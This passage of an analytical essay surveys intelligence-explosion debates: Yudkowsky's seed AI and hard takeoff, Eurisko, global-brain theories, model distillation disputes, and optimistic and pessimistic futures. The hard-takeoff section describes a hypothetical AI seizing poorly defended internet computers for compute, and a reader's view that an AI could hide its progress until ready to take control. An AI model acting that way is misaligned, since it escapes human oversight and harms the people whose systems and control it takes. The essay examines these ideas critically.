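The argument depends on whether each improvement reveals enough new ones to make the next step possible. Yudkowsky compared this to a ladder, where the view from each rung must be good enough to find the next, and to a row of dominoes, where the spacing matters more than the size of the first one. *Recursion Magic*, another of his 2008 essays, works through a case in which the dominoes are too far apart. An optimizing compiler is a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If it makes itself 20% faster, it can use the time saved to search for further savings, and the total gain becomes 24%, then 24.8%, and levels off at 25%. Each gain is only a fifth of the one before it, whereas a runaway would require each gain to trigger another at least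 as large.

He did not expect a seed AI to begin with runaway self-improvement. A weak AI would understand only small parts of itself, and its programmers would do nearly all the useful work. The paper describes stages in which the machine contributes more and more, until it makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, though less well. He thought such a machine might overtake its programmers at programming before it matched human intelligence in general. People did not evolve to write software, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who works one dot at a time. An AI could have something like a sense of sight for code.

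The 2002 paper does not forecast how long any of this would take. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no idea where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would then go. He had been bolder in 1998, when Hanson asked on the extropians list why an isolated AI should find a long run of easy improvements. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that a seed AI would advance in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each increase in intelligence either enables the next or fails to. He cited the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans, as a similar snap in nature. Even then he conceded that people might watch the snap in slow motion if the machine were slow enough, which means a sharp transition could still take years.

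### Eurisko

The supporters' favourite example of a program that changed its own methods was Eurisko. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 as the successor to AM, a program that explored mathematics. AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language LISP. It eventually failed because it could not discover good new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the fields it had opened up. Lenat therefore decided to make heuristics a field for Eurisko to explore.

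Lenat (1983) reported in *EURISKO* that getting a program to discover useful new heuristics was much harder than he expected. LISP has close ties to mathematics, so a random change to a mathematical concept written in LISP often gave another useful concept. The same kinds of change to a heuristic almost always gave a useless or harmful rule. Lenat solved the problem by designing a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as its conditions and actions. Small changes to these parts usually made sense.

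Eurisko worked in eight areas, including number theory, the design of three-dimensional computer chips, and the search for heuristics that help find heuristics. Its best-known success was designing fleets that won the championship of the war game Traveller, although it had never played against a human before.

Eurisko had only limited success at modifying itself. Lenat had stored its control procedure in a form that it could edit, hoping that it would make useful changes. The changes always caused bugs, which he attributed to the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Eurisko also gradually ran out of things to try in Traveller. Its separate list of tasks for the game shrank until, days later, the program merged it back into the list for games in general.

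*Recursion Magic* offers an explanation of why Eurisko stalled. The program could alter even the rules that altered its rules, but it did so blindly or by simple procedures. Its improvements ran out even though Lenat helped by removing bad heuristics himself. Yudkowsky thought the program lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the possibilities. If so, self-modification would be powerful only in a machine that was already fairly intelligent, as the 2002 paper had also concluded.

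Other explanations fit equally well. A reader of the essay pointed out that Lenat had his own theory of the failure, which led him to move on to Cyc, a project to give a computer a vast store of everyday knowledge. Another reader thought that all insights, in people as well as machines, eventually run out as Eurisko's did. One stalled program can't show which explanation is right. Outsiders also had trouble studying Eurisko. The forum post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* complained that Lenat had never released the source code and that his introductory paper left programmers mystified about how the program worked. In 1998 Yudkowsky had used Eurisko to support his prediction of snaps and bottlenecks, but it is evidence only for the bottlenecks.

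### The case as restated in 2008

Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete, including the converging series and the paper on seed AI. He also said that the singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. But he kept the conclusion and defended it again in blog essays during a debate with Hanson.

The central essay, Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), explains recursion with the example of a bond. If an investor spends the interest, wealth grows by a constant amount each year, following y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, wealth follows dy/dt = my and grows exponentially. Human research already builds on its own results in this way, and an AI that improved its own thinking would add another feedback loop. Yudkowsky expected such a system either to stall quickly or to "go FOOM", meaning to improve explosively. He compared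 a soft takeoff to flying through a keyhole, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

The equation doesn't support the keyhole argument because, as one reader objected, m can have any value, and no particular value separates slow growth from fast. Yudkowsky gave a better reason, based on time scales. He argued that few of the possible speeds of self-improvement would happen to suit human observers, just as most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for people. A reader named Phil replied that people would do the early work on the AI, perhaps for many years, and that the machine would depend on the human economy for some time after that. If so, the process would start at a human pace because it depended on people, and the comparison with temperature fails for at least the first part of the takeoff.

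The essay also describes how an AI that improves itself slowly might suddenly speed up. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it had already identified. It then gains computing power by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet, or by earning enough money to rent them. How much this speeds up self-improvement depends on the program. A brute-force chess program needs exponentially more computing power to rise steadily in rank, while human players seem to improve steadily with steady study. For an AI somewhere in between, he guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make self-improvement ten times as fast.

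That alone would cut the fifty years to five. The rest of the jump has to come from a chain reaction, which Yudkowsky compared to one in a pile of uranium, where adding more of the same material can turn a fading reaction into a growing one. He expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook on the subject. He thought this ability would appear at roughly human-level intelligence.

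Yudkowsky gave no equation for the whole process and doubted that anyone could calculate its course, because jumps and bottlenecks would make any smooth model inaccurate. Phil asked how he could then rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate the size of a target without knowing where an object will land. That is true, but the estimate still requires some idea of which paths are likely, and the essay offers only analogies. In a 2013 report on the returns from using intelligence to increase intelligence, Yudkowsky called the subject an open problem.

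### Would anyone notice?

Phil also distinguished the speed of a takeoff from the lack of warning, which the phrase "hard takeoff" tends to combine. To Phil, the phrase meant an explosion without warning. If the explosion could not begin until a machine could rewrite a textbook, people might have years or decades of warning, however fast the final stage was. Another reader thought people would be unable to react even to a takeoff lasting six months, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it was ready to take control.

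Some of the premises do make surprise more likely. With a hardware overhang, a single laboratory could supply the last missing idea without having bought any unusual equipment. A machine that was especially good at programming could start improving itself while still poor at conversation or everyday reasoning, so observers waiting for all-round human ability would be watching for the wrong sign. Fast thinking also shortens the time between a warning and whatever follows it.

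None of the five premises establishes that the machine would improve in secret. For that, it would need a reason to hide its progress and the skill to deceive its developers, and they would have to miss both the change in its behaviour and the computing power it was using.

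## Shared knowledge: machines that copy what they learn, and the global brain

Yudkowsky counted copying as one of several advantages machine minds would have. Kurzweil thought it was enough for machines to surpass people. Whatever one machine learned would also soon be available everywhere. Other writers expected knowledge to be shared without any single superhuman machine. They thought the internet would join people and computers into one distributed intelligence, which they called the global brain.

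### Downloading French

In his 2008 article for Scientific American, Kurzweil argued that computers would "necessarily soar past" human intelligence once they reached it. His example was learning French. A person who knows French can't transfer the knowledge to somebody else, because it consists of intricate patterns of connections and chemical concentrations that nobody can quickly copy into another brain. A machine could immediately pass on what it had learned to billions of others. Kurzweil concluded that machines would eventually master everything that they and people know between them.

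Copying adds breadth to machines' knowledge more directly than depth. If a billion machines download the French that one machine learned, they know it no better than that machine does. They gain more if each learns something different and shares it. A machine that had collected every human specialty would outdo any one person at problems that require several of them. But to go beyond what people know, machines would also have to make discoveries, and the copying argument doesn't show how fast they would do so.

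Machines can also copy one another's knowledge at any level of ability. The argument is therefore a reason to expect them to know more than any person well before they can do everything a person can, but not to expect a sudden change when they reach human ability.

### A memory for the whole planet

People hoped to make knowledge universally available before computers existed. In *World Brain*, the English novelist H. G. Wells (1937) proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia. A large staff would keep an index of all human knowledge up to date, and people anywhere could view microfilm copies of the documents on screens. Libraries in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa could each hold an exact copy in case others were destroyed. Editors would prepare summaries for homes and schools. Wells thought a common ideology based on the encyclopaedia might replace human conflict with unity.

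Wells's copies would have been as exact as Kurzweil's, but they were copies of documents, so a student would still have had to learn French from the film. Someone would also have had to decide what went into the summaries. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) contrasts Wells's hope with George Orwell's warning, a few years later, about the totalitarian power of an organisation that claims a monopoly on truth.

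Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, tried to turn such visions into a working theory. His *Conceptions of a Global Brain* traces the idea to three traditions and finds a weakness in each.

Wells and the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet belong to encyclopedism, the attempt to build a universal store of knowledge. In 1935 Otlet imagined people calling up any text on a personal screen from an armchair. Heylighen thought such planners underestimated how hard it is to unify knowledge that keeps changing and depends on context. The semantic web was a plan to label online information so that computers could answer questions such as which birds cannot fly. It ran into this problem because users could not agree on strict categories.

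Organicism treats society as a living body, with roads as its arteries and factories as its digestive system. The nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer developed the comparison in detail but thought it failed for the mind, since a society has no single organ that thinks. Heylighen complains that organicists overlook conflict and so tend to defend the existing order. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, for instance, calmed rebellious commoners by arguing that the hands should not rise against the other organs.

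Emergentists expect a higher consciousness to arise once enough minds are in contact. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin called the worldwide network of thought the noosphere, and in 1982 the physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" for a similar idea. Russell and a later follower argued that the world would soon have about as many people as a brain has neurons, which they put at 10 billion. Heylighen replied that the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons, and that matching that number would not explain how or why a new level of mind should appear.

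### How the web was to learn from its users

Heylighen's own mechanism is stigmergy, in which one individual's changes to shared surroundings prompt others to act. An ant that finds food leaves a scent on the trail, and the ants that follow it make the scent stronger. Heylighen applies this to the web in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. In 1996 he and his doctoral student Johan Bollen designed rules for strengthening links that people use often and weakening the rest. If many readers went from page A to page B and then to page C, the rules would eventually add a direct link from A to C. Connections between neurons seem to change similarly when the brain learns.

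When Heylighen wrote about these rules in 2007, nobody had applied them to the whole web. But he thought PageRank, Google's method of ranking a page by the links that lead to it, had a similar effect. Each author who links to a useful page makes it easier for other people to find.

Ranking only guides people to existing knowledge. Heylighen pointed to Wikipedia as an example of how people produce new knowledge. Its contributors mostly never meet, but by responding to the text that earlier contributors left, they can produce a coherent article without a plan or a manager.

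The link rules reward pages for being popular, even if they are false. Readers also follow a trail partly because it is already prominent, so an early mistake can attract the traffic that keeps it prominent. Wikipedia partly avoids this problem because people can correct the text. Heylighen acknowledged in the same paper that a discovery published online might change the world within days but would more probably get buried under less relevant material.

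He expected people to share because knowledge, unlike food or fuel, doesn't shrink when others use it. Publishing on the web costs almost nothing, and authors may gain a reputation and useful corrections. This reasoning works for an encyclopedia article, but not for knowledge that is valuable because competitors lack it. According to Heylighen's own theory of progress, whoever achieves more with the same investment wins, and rivals must catch up or disappear, which gives companies a motive for secrecy.

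### The singularity of 2040

Heylighen also thought that sharing would speed up invention, and that faster invention would improve the means of sharing. To express this kind of feedback, he borrowed a model of world population from Andrey Korotayev and colleagues:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

Here N is population, T is the level of technology, and a, b and c are constants. In the first equation, population grows towards bT, the number of people that current technology can support. In the second, technology improves faster when there is more of it to build on and when there are more people to invent things.

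If population stays close to its limit, N is about equal to bT, and the two equations reduce to dN/dt = cN². The solution is N = 1/(c(t* − t)), which becomes infinite at the date t*. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series, but here the extra researchers are people.

The model accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. After that, families became smaller and population fell below the model's predictions. Heylighen suggested that the rapid growth had moved to "human potential", which includes health, wealth and education, but he admitted that this is difficult to quantify. The revised model therefore lacks the support of the population data that made the original convincing.

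He compared speeds of communication as evidence that technology was still accelerating. He estimated that a letter carried on horseback moved 0.03 bits per second, a telegraph 3, a 1960s computer connection 300, and the best fibre-optic cables in 2007 billions. The last increase is by far the steepest, but cable speed is a poor measure of how quickly people discover things.

The paper's abstract presents a singularity "around 2040" as an extrapolation of the growth model. Heylighen did not fit the model to obtain this date, however. He summarised four forecasts by other people:

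| Forecast | Based on | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Machine intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Heinz von Foerster and colleagues | World population | 2026 |
| Kurzweil | Technological trends | 2045 |
| Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette | Population, economic and financial growth | 2052, give or take ten years |

These forecasts concern different quantities, so their rough agreement only weakly supports any one date. Heylighen allowed an error of a decade or two and considered the date much less important than the transition. Von Foerster's 1960 paper named Friday 13 November 2026 in its title. By that day, population had been falling behind the paper's curve for more than sixty years.

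### One mind or a whole society

Yudkowsky expected more from one large mind than from many separate ones. Heylighen (2013), in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, argues instead for a superhuman intelligence spread across all the people and artefacts on the internet. He calls this network omniscient in the practical sense that it would know everything needed to solve our problems. He also lists dangers on the way, including "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality.

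The two arrangements differ most in who controls access. The owner of a single all-knowing machine can decide who may use it and for what, but no one person could cut others off from knowledge that a whole society holds. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, therefore expects a global brain to bring more freedom and diversity, although readers may fear a totalitarian system. He also predicts a global consensus on values and standards in the decades after 2007.

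The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research takes the distributed view further. In a talk covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system. By that definition, superintelligence can't arrive suddenly, because it is already here. But Vinge and Yudkowsky were concerned with when a machine will far surpass individual people, and Weyl's definition leaves that question open.

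Schneider describes a mix of the two arrangements. Increasingly capable AI services would connect users, cloud platforms and household devices into one or more global brains, and people would both supply and receive information. Companies would still own the services. One brain might grow out of the products of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Schneider also worries that rival services could interact to form a larger system that nobody designed and that existing safety methods could not control.

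### Sharing answers

More than a billion people used AI by December 2026, and they have a version of Wells's planetary memory. The shared web helped make this possible because companies trained language models on huge amounts of text from websites and books. Robert Wright describes an AI as something that has "soaked up" the knowledge distributed across the noosphere (quoted in a review of his book *The God Test*, Undark, 2026). He expects AIs to make up a growing share of the global brain's neurons.

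Heylighen expected the web itself to become intelligent through use, but companies instead trained separate models on its contents, and they own those models. This may also weaken the incentive he relied on, because an author gets neither reputation nor corrections from people who read only a chatbot's answer.

Chatbots also don't reliably provide Wells's common understanding. Schneider points out that language models make things up and tend to agree with what a user already believes. Two people with opposite opinions can ask the same model the same question and both become more confident in their views.

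### Sharing skills

Kurzweil was right that machines can copy skills exactly. A trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can load onto as many computers as it can afford. Every copy has the same ability in French. These models also gained broad knowledge early, as one would expect from the copying argument. Schneider calls them savants because they can draw on much of the internet and write ten pages in seconds, yet make mistakes that normal adults do not.

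Kurzweil also pictured machines immediately sharing anything that one of them learned, which fits current models less well. Companies usually keep a model's numbers fixed while people are using it, so a solution that one copy finds reaches the others only if somebody stores it where they can read it or uses it in later training. A developer also can't simply copy knowledge of French from one company's model to another's, because networks that learned French separately represent it with different numbers.

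Developers get around this with distillation, in which they collect a strong model's answers to many questions and train another model on them. The second model has to learn the skill, much as a person would, but its developers don't need the first model's file or its owner's consent, as long as they can get the answers.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, identifies the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the agencies said the companies sent requests by several routes to gain unauthorised access, breaking the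 American companies' terms of use. They also said teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but defended distillation too. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described it as a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The two governments were far from the consensus about standards that Heylighen had predicted.

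US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese developers could never get ahead because they distil American models. That would be plausible for a company that only distilled, since its model would mostly learn what the American one could already do. But a company can also do its own research and spend the money it saves through distillation on improving its model further. The public accusations and replies don't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation.

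### Sharing the means to build

A company can sell its model's answers to everyone without revealing how to build the next model, even if a rival copies some of the current model's skills. Building the next model takes training methods, data, advanced chips and a great deal of money. The leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and US-led restrictions deny China some of the most advanced technology. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest public models, and the leading laboratories have even stronger models they have not released.

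The ability to build matters most for an intelligence explosion, because Good's argument starts with a machine that can design a better machine. A laboratory could use an unreleased model for this work while the public could use only an older one. Wide access to answers therefore doesn't guarantee that many people would take part in a takeoff, or even know that one had begun.

Companies also have reasons other than profit to withhold knowledge. Joy had warned that widely available knowledge could enable mass destruction, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptography.

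## Optimistic scenarios: merger, abundance and a benevolent superintelligence

Kurzweil, Moravec and Yudkowsky all expected machines to far surpass unaided human minds, and each described a future in which people did well anyway. Kurzweil expected people to become part of the machines. Moravec expected them to live on taxes from robot companies. Yudkowsky hoped that a superintelligence would look after them because its builders had designed it to. All three assumed that much greater intelligence would bring material abundance.

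### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil's route starts with medicine. By 2001 some deaf people had cochlear implants, and some Parkinson's patients had brain implants. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) expected later devices to need no surgery. Robots the size of blood cells, like those he wanted for scanning brains, would travel through the capillaries and exchange signals with neurons. They could replace signals from a person's senses with those of a virtual world. They could also add to the brain's hundred trillion connections, eventually multiplying them by a million.

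The biological part of such a mind stays the same size while the rest improves as fast as computers do. Kurzweil expected machine computing to overtake that of all human brains around 2030, after which most thinking would happen outside neurons. In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he added that people could then back up their knowledge, skills and personality, and eventually do without biological bodies. Humans would face no separate rival, because the superhuman minds would be enhanced people or machines that had grown out of human civilisation. Anyone who refused the implants would see the machines as "transcendent servants". Kurzweil had said in 2001 that meeting such people's wishes would take only a trivial part of the machines' intellectual power.

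The merger scenario works only if people can merge with machines about as early as free-standing machines overtake them. Kurzweil predicted the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025 and human-level AI in 2029, which left a margin of four years. AI has advanced roughly on his schedule, but separate machines are arriving before the means to merge with them. In 2026, brain implants are still mainly for patients, and nobody has robots in the bloodstream that connect the brain to a computer.

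He also gave no reason why the machines should go on serving people who stay biological. Doing so might take few of their resources, but that doesn't give them a motive. Calling the machines human because human civilisation produced them doesn't establish what their aims would be. In the same 2006 article he wrote that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled".

Uploading also raises the question of whether the person survives. Kurzweil thought a person is a pattern, like the ripple around a rock in a stream, which persists although the water keeps changing. This is a fair argument that someone could survive the gradual replacement of their neurons. It is a weaker argument that they could survive as a backup, because a copy can run while the original is still alive, and the original would still lose as much by dying.

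### Moravec's long retirement

Moravec expected most people to remain human and stop working. He set out the economics in his essay *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), and reused its title and some of its text for a chapter of *Robot*.

In earlier rounds of automation, shorter hours and new service jobs eventually absorbed the displaced workers. Moravec thought this would stop happening once robots did nearly everything. People might earn a living by amusing one another, but robots don't buy entertainment, so the money people spent on food and goods would flow into automated companies and never return. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

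The owners of the robot companies would still collect profits, but Moravec expected everyone else to outvote them. Governments would tax the companies, pay the money out through the pension system, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he said that redistribution was the only answer, despite his "free-market reflexes". He thought incentives to work harder made no sense when even the best human workers could not compete with the machines.

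The companies would also have to obey, so Moravec proposed building corporate law, including human rights and antitrust rules, into the artificial minds that ran them, like the built-in laws of the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. A company designed this way would not want to cheat. If one went wrong anyway, the others' built-in rules would make them withhold services from it or suppress it by force.

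In Moravec's scenario, anyone who wanted to become much more than a healthy, clever human would have to give up the vote, the pension and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to settle in space. Companies would also move large and dangerous research projects to space, and some of these projects would outlive their parent firms. Moravec called the former humans and former companies "Exes". Free of taxes and human voters, they would redesign themselves as they liked, and those that fell behind would probably be eaten by their neighbours. Fehlinger (2001), in *Disquieting transhumanism*, quoted these passages of *Robot* to a mailing list to show that Moravec "paints some pretty scary pictures himself".

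Some of Moravec's own details make the arrangement on Earth look fragile. To win customers, the companies would build increasingly accurate models of human psychology and steer people with subtle nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers", even though those people's votes are supposed to keep the companies under control. Communities that taxed companies too heavily would also lose them to other communities, which limits the pension. When an interviewer quoted by Elon University suggested that the system seemed unstable, Moravec agreed and said that everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the corporate laws.

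Moravec could accept this because he cared less than most people about how long humanity's retirement lasted. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that "tame" superintelligences might support people for a while, but the future belonged to the "wild" ones. He regarded the robots as humanity's children and thought people should bow out when they could no longer contribute. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of the book, compares the retired humans to pets or animals in a nature reserve. Readers who don't regard the machines as their children may find this forecast bleak.

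### Yudkowsky's Sysop

Yudkowsky wanted people to remain part of the future. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he described a seed AI that becomes superhuman while keeping the goal of benefiting people. He summarized that goal as eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He called the successful machine a Transition Guide and thought it would probably turn itself into a Sysop (system operator). The Sysop would control matter throughout the Solar System much as an operating system controls a computer.

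In the transition, the AI first develops molecular manufacturing by the quickest available route, then builds a Sysop or becomes one. The Sysop spreads tiny machines across the Earth, then offers each person the choice of staying behind or uploading and receiving a six-billionth of the Solar System. People could then do whatever they liked with the matter they owned, as long as they harmed nobody. For example, someone who tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get the equivalent of an "illegal operation" error.

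Yudkowsky used a criticism of *Diaspora*, a 1997 novel by Greg Egan in which uploaded people live peacefully in many independent communities, to explain why one system should cover everything. He argued that if attack is easier than defence, a single aggressive superintelligence can destroy everyone who lacks strong enough protection. If defence is easier, a ruler can torture trillions of minds behind walls that no outsider can break. He compared the repeated creation of new superintelligences to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance that none is an aggressor is 37% after a hundred and less than 1% after five hundred.

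With a Sysop, the risk is taken only once, but everything then depends on that one machine. Yudkowsky trusted it because he thought the tendency to abuse power had evolved in humans and a designed mind would not share it. This removes one motive for harm, but a machine with slightly wrong goals could still do great harm without any desire for power, and nobody would be able to correct it.

He did not want programmers to decide in advance whether there should be a Sysop. The AI was to choose one only if it predicted that people would be better off with it. If the AI found that no single entity could safely hold so much power, friendliness would require independent civilisations. This safeguard works only if the AI's goals are already right.

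### Why hurry?

The Singularity Institute was founded to bring this about sooner. In *Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), which announced his first essay on the subject, Yudkowsky offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" His *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) proposed an institution for this purpose, and the Institute followed in July 2000.

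One reason was the number of people dying in the meantime. The later version of *Staring into the Singularity* puts it at 150,000 a day and calls these deaths unnecessary. Kurzweil made a similar appeal on behalf of the billions who were ill or poor, and thought nobody could tell cancer patients that research would stop because terrorists might misuse it.

At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay, or 0.9% of the six billion then alive. If only those people count, and success is certain to end all death, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.9 percentage points. If success is only 50% likely, hurrying saves half as many people on average, and the threshold falls to about 0.45 points. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom also counted future generations and calculated that cutting the risk by one percentage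 point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The daily deaths are a strong reason to hurry only for someone who thinks waiting would do little for safety.

Yudkowsky thought waiting would make things worse. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, he argued that faster computers reduce the insight needed to build an AI but do not make it easier to give one good goals. With enough computing power, any good hacker might succeed, and eventually somebody might create an AI by accident. He therefore wanted friendly AI to arrive soon after computers became fast enough, while only the most capable researchers could build an AI.

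The order of inventions mattered too. A friendly AI could help people handle molecular manufacturing, for example by working on defences while refusing to design weapons. Safe molecular manufacturing would do much less to make AI safe, and the powerful tiny computers it made possible would make an unfriendly AI easier to build.

Yudkowsky rejected both regulation and a halt to research as ways to slow AI development. He thought regulators would require appealing but unworkable features, such as unbreakable laws of obedience, and no court could check whether a project had understood friendliness. Joy wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous research. Yudkowsky replied that humanity could not act collectively to do so, and suggested trying it first with nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He argued that if law-abiding countries stopped, computers would keep improving and the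 first AI would come from a state or group that cared less about safety. He proposed instead to speed up the technology he preferred, an approach that could start to help before its supporters had any political power.

He also thought that safety would add little time, since giving an AI good goals should take less than a tenth as much programming as building the rest of it. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that an automated search could produce an AI as well as a human designer could. Programmers would then spend most of their effort on good goals, and a project that skipped them would win. In that case, he thought, humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. Modern AI is closer to this exception than to his main case, because it gets most of its abilities from training. The race with molecular manufacturing has mattered less than he expected,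 since AI has advanced far while molecular manufacturing remains hypothetical.

The policy puzzled some sympathetic readers. In an exchange quoted in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a questioner asked why the Institute should hasten an event that it thought more likely than not to be a disaster. The respondent began by saying that the Institute wanted to do work that made friendly AI more probable. That aim differs from hastening the event and can require delay. Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known pessimists about AI.

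### From intelligence to abundance

Kurzweil gave the most direct argument that intelligence leads to abundance. He pointed out that a camera or a clock contained only pennies' worth of raw materials, and that the rest of its value came from knowledge. He expected knowledge to make up almost 100% of the value of products by 2030, when people would make nearly anything they needed by downloading a design.

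The camera example shows that knowledge is valuable while it is scarce. If AI makes designs almost free, competition brings the price down to the cost of materials, energy, equipment and land. Cameras would get cheaper, but the price of flats in central London would not fall much, because most of it is for the location. How much people gain from extra intelligence depends on what limits the supply of each good.

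| Main limit | Example | What more intelligence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Software, mathematical proofs, product designs | Remove most of the limit |
| Experiments | New medicines | Choose better experiments, so that fewer are needed |
| Materials and energy | Steel, electricity, land | Use less and find substitutes |
| Law | Drug approval, building permits | Prepare better evidence, but people still decide |
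| Distribution | Income, medicines for poor countries | Lower the cost, but people still decide who pays |

The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster a product can be developed. If thinking takes up a share s of the development time and AI makes it k times as fast, development takes (1 − s) + s/k times as long as before. If a medicine takes ten years to develop and three of them are spent on thinking, infinitely fast thinking still leaves seven years of tests and trials.

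Kurzweil's 2001 forecast for medicine was far off. He expected that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, but in the United States it rose by less than two years over the whole decade.

Yudkowsky's shortcut to molecular manufacturing has also been partly tested. He thought an AI that could work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence (the protein folding problem) could order custom DNA from commercial laboratories and have the technology about as soon as they could deliver. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins accurately. Biologists found this very useful, but it did not lead to molecular manufacturing. A superintelligence might still achieve it, but solving protein folding was not enough, because designing a working machine takes much more than predicting a shape.

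Distribution remains a problem even under a Sysop. Yudkowsky noted that a superintelligence would not care how much money anyone had. But people who can copy themselves could multiply until their shares of the Solar System were too small to live on. He suggested that the parents of a new mind should have to give it enough matter and computing power to survive. Moravec's pensions address a more ordinary problem, in which machines can make plenty for everyone but most people have no income.

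### The hope since 2024

The heads of two leading AI companies have revived the optimistic case. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the takeoff had already started and that people would experience it as gradual. He saw intelligence and energy as the main limits on human progress and thought that with plenty of both, plus good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He suggested that people build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, then have those robots mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories to make more. This is close to Moravec's robot industry, and "good governance" covers the questions about taxes and ownership that Moravec discussed at length. Like Kurzweil, Altman also expected some people to connect their brains to computers.

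Dario Amodei of Anthropic paid much more attention to the limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asked what AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could do, and listed what might hold it back: slow physical processes, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. For these reasons he rejected the idea that such AI would transform the world within days. He expected it to achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

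That is a tenfold speed-up, which by the formula above requires everything except thinking to take less than a tenth of the original total time. So even on Amodei's view, most of the gain has to come from doing fewer, better or more parallel experiments, rather than from faster thought. He argued that many clinical trials are long because the drugs work only slightly, and detecting a small effect takes many patients. Trials of a very effective drug can be faster, as they were for the Covid vaccines. He was less confident that the benefits would reach poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions can block even cheap and proven treatments.

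Amodei used CRISPR as an example of a discovery that could have come sooner. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. More intelligence might have shortened that delay, but biologists also had to work out in the laboratory how the system cuts DNA, where faster thinking would have saved less time.

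## Pessimistic scenarios: loss of control, war and extinction

The optimistic plans relied on people using powerful technology sensibly and on machines continuing to serve them. Pessimists saw four ways this could fail. People might use self-copying technology to kill on a vast scale. Machines might displace people just by outcompeting them. People might fight a world war over whether to build such machines. Or a superintelligence might pursue a goal that its makers had specified badly. Precautions against one of these dangers often do little against another, and several of the dangers could arise without a sudden takeoff.

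### Mass destruction by small groups

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his worry to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, whom he respected, told him that they might arrive soon. The following summer a physicist convinced him that molecular electronics had become practical, and he concluded that computers could keep improving at their usual rate for another thirty years.

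Joy's main argument was that the new technologies of the 21st century could be easier to misuse than the weapons of the 20th. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required large programmes. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause what Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, which would spread the knowledge widely.

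Self-replication increased the danger, because a robot or microbe that copies itself can go on multiplying, whereas a bomb explodes only once. If a machine with the mass of a bacterium, about 10^−15 kilograms, copied itself every hour, and every copy did the same, there would be about 10^30 machines after 100 doublings, or just over four days. Their combined mass would be 10^15 kilograms, which is comparable to the mass of all life on Earth. Real replicators would slow down much earlier as they ran short of energy and raw materials, but the potential for such fast growth is why Joy thought humanity could not risk even one accident of this kind.

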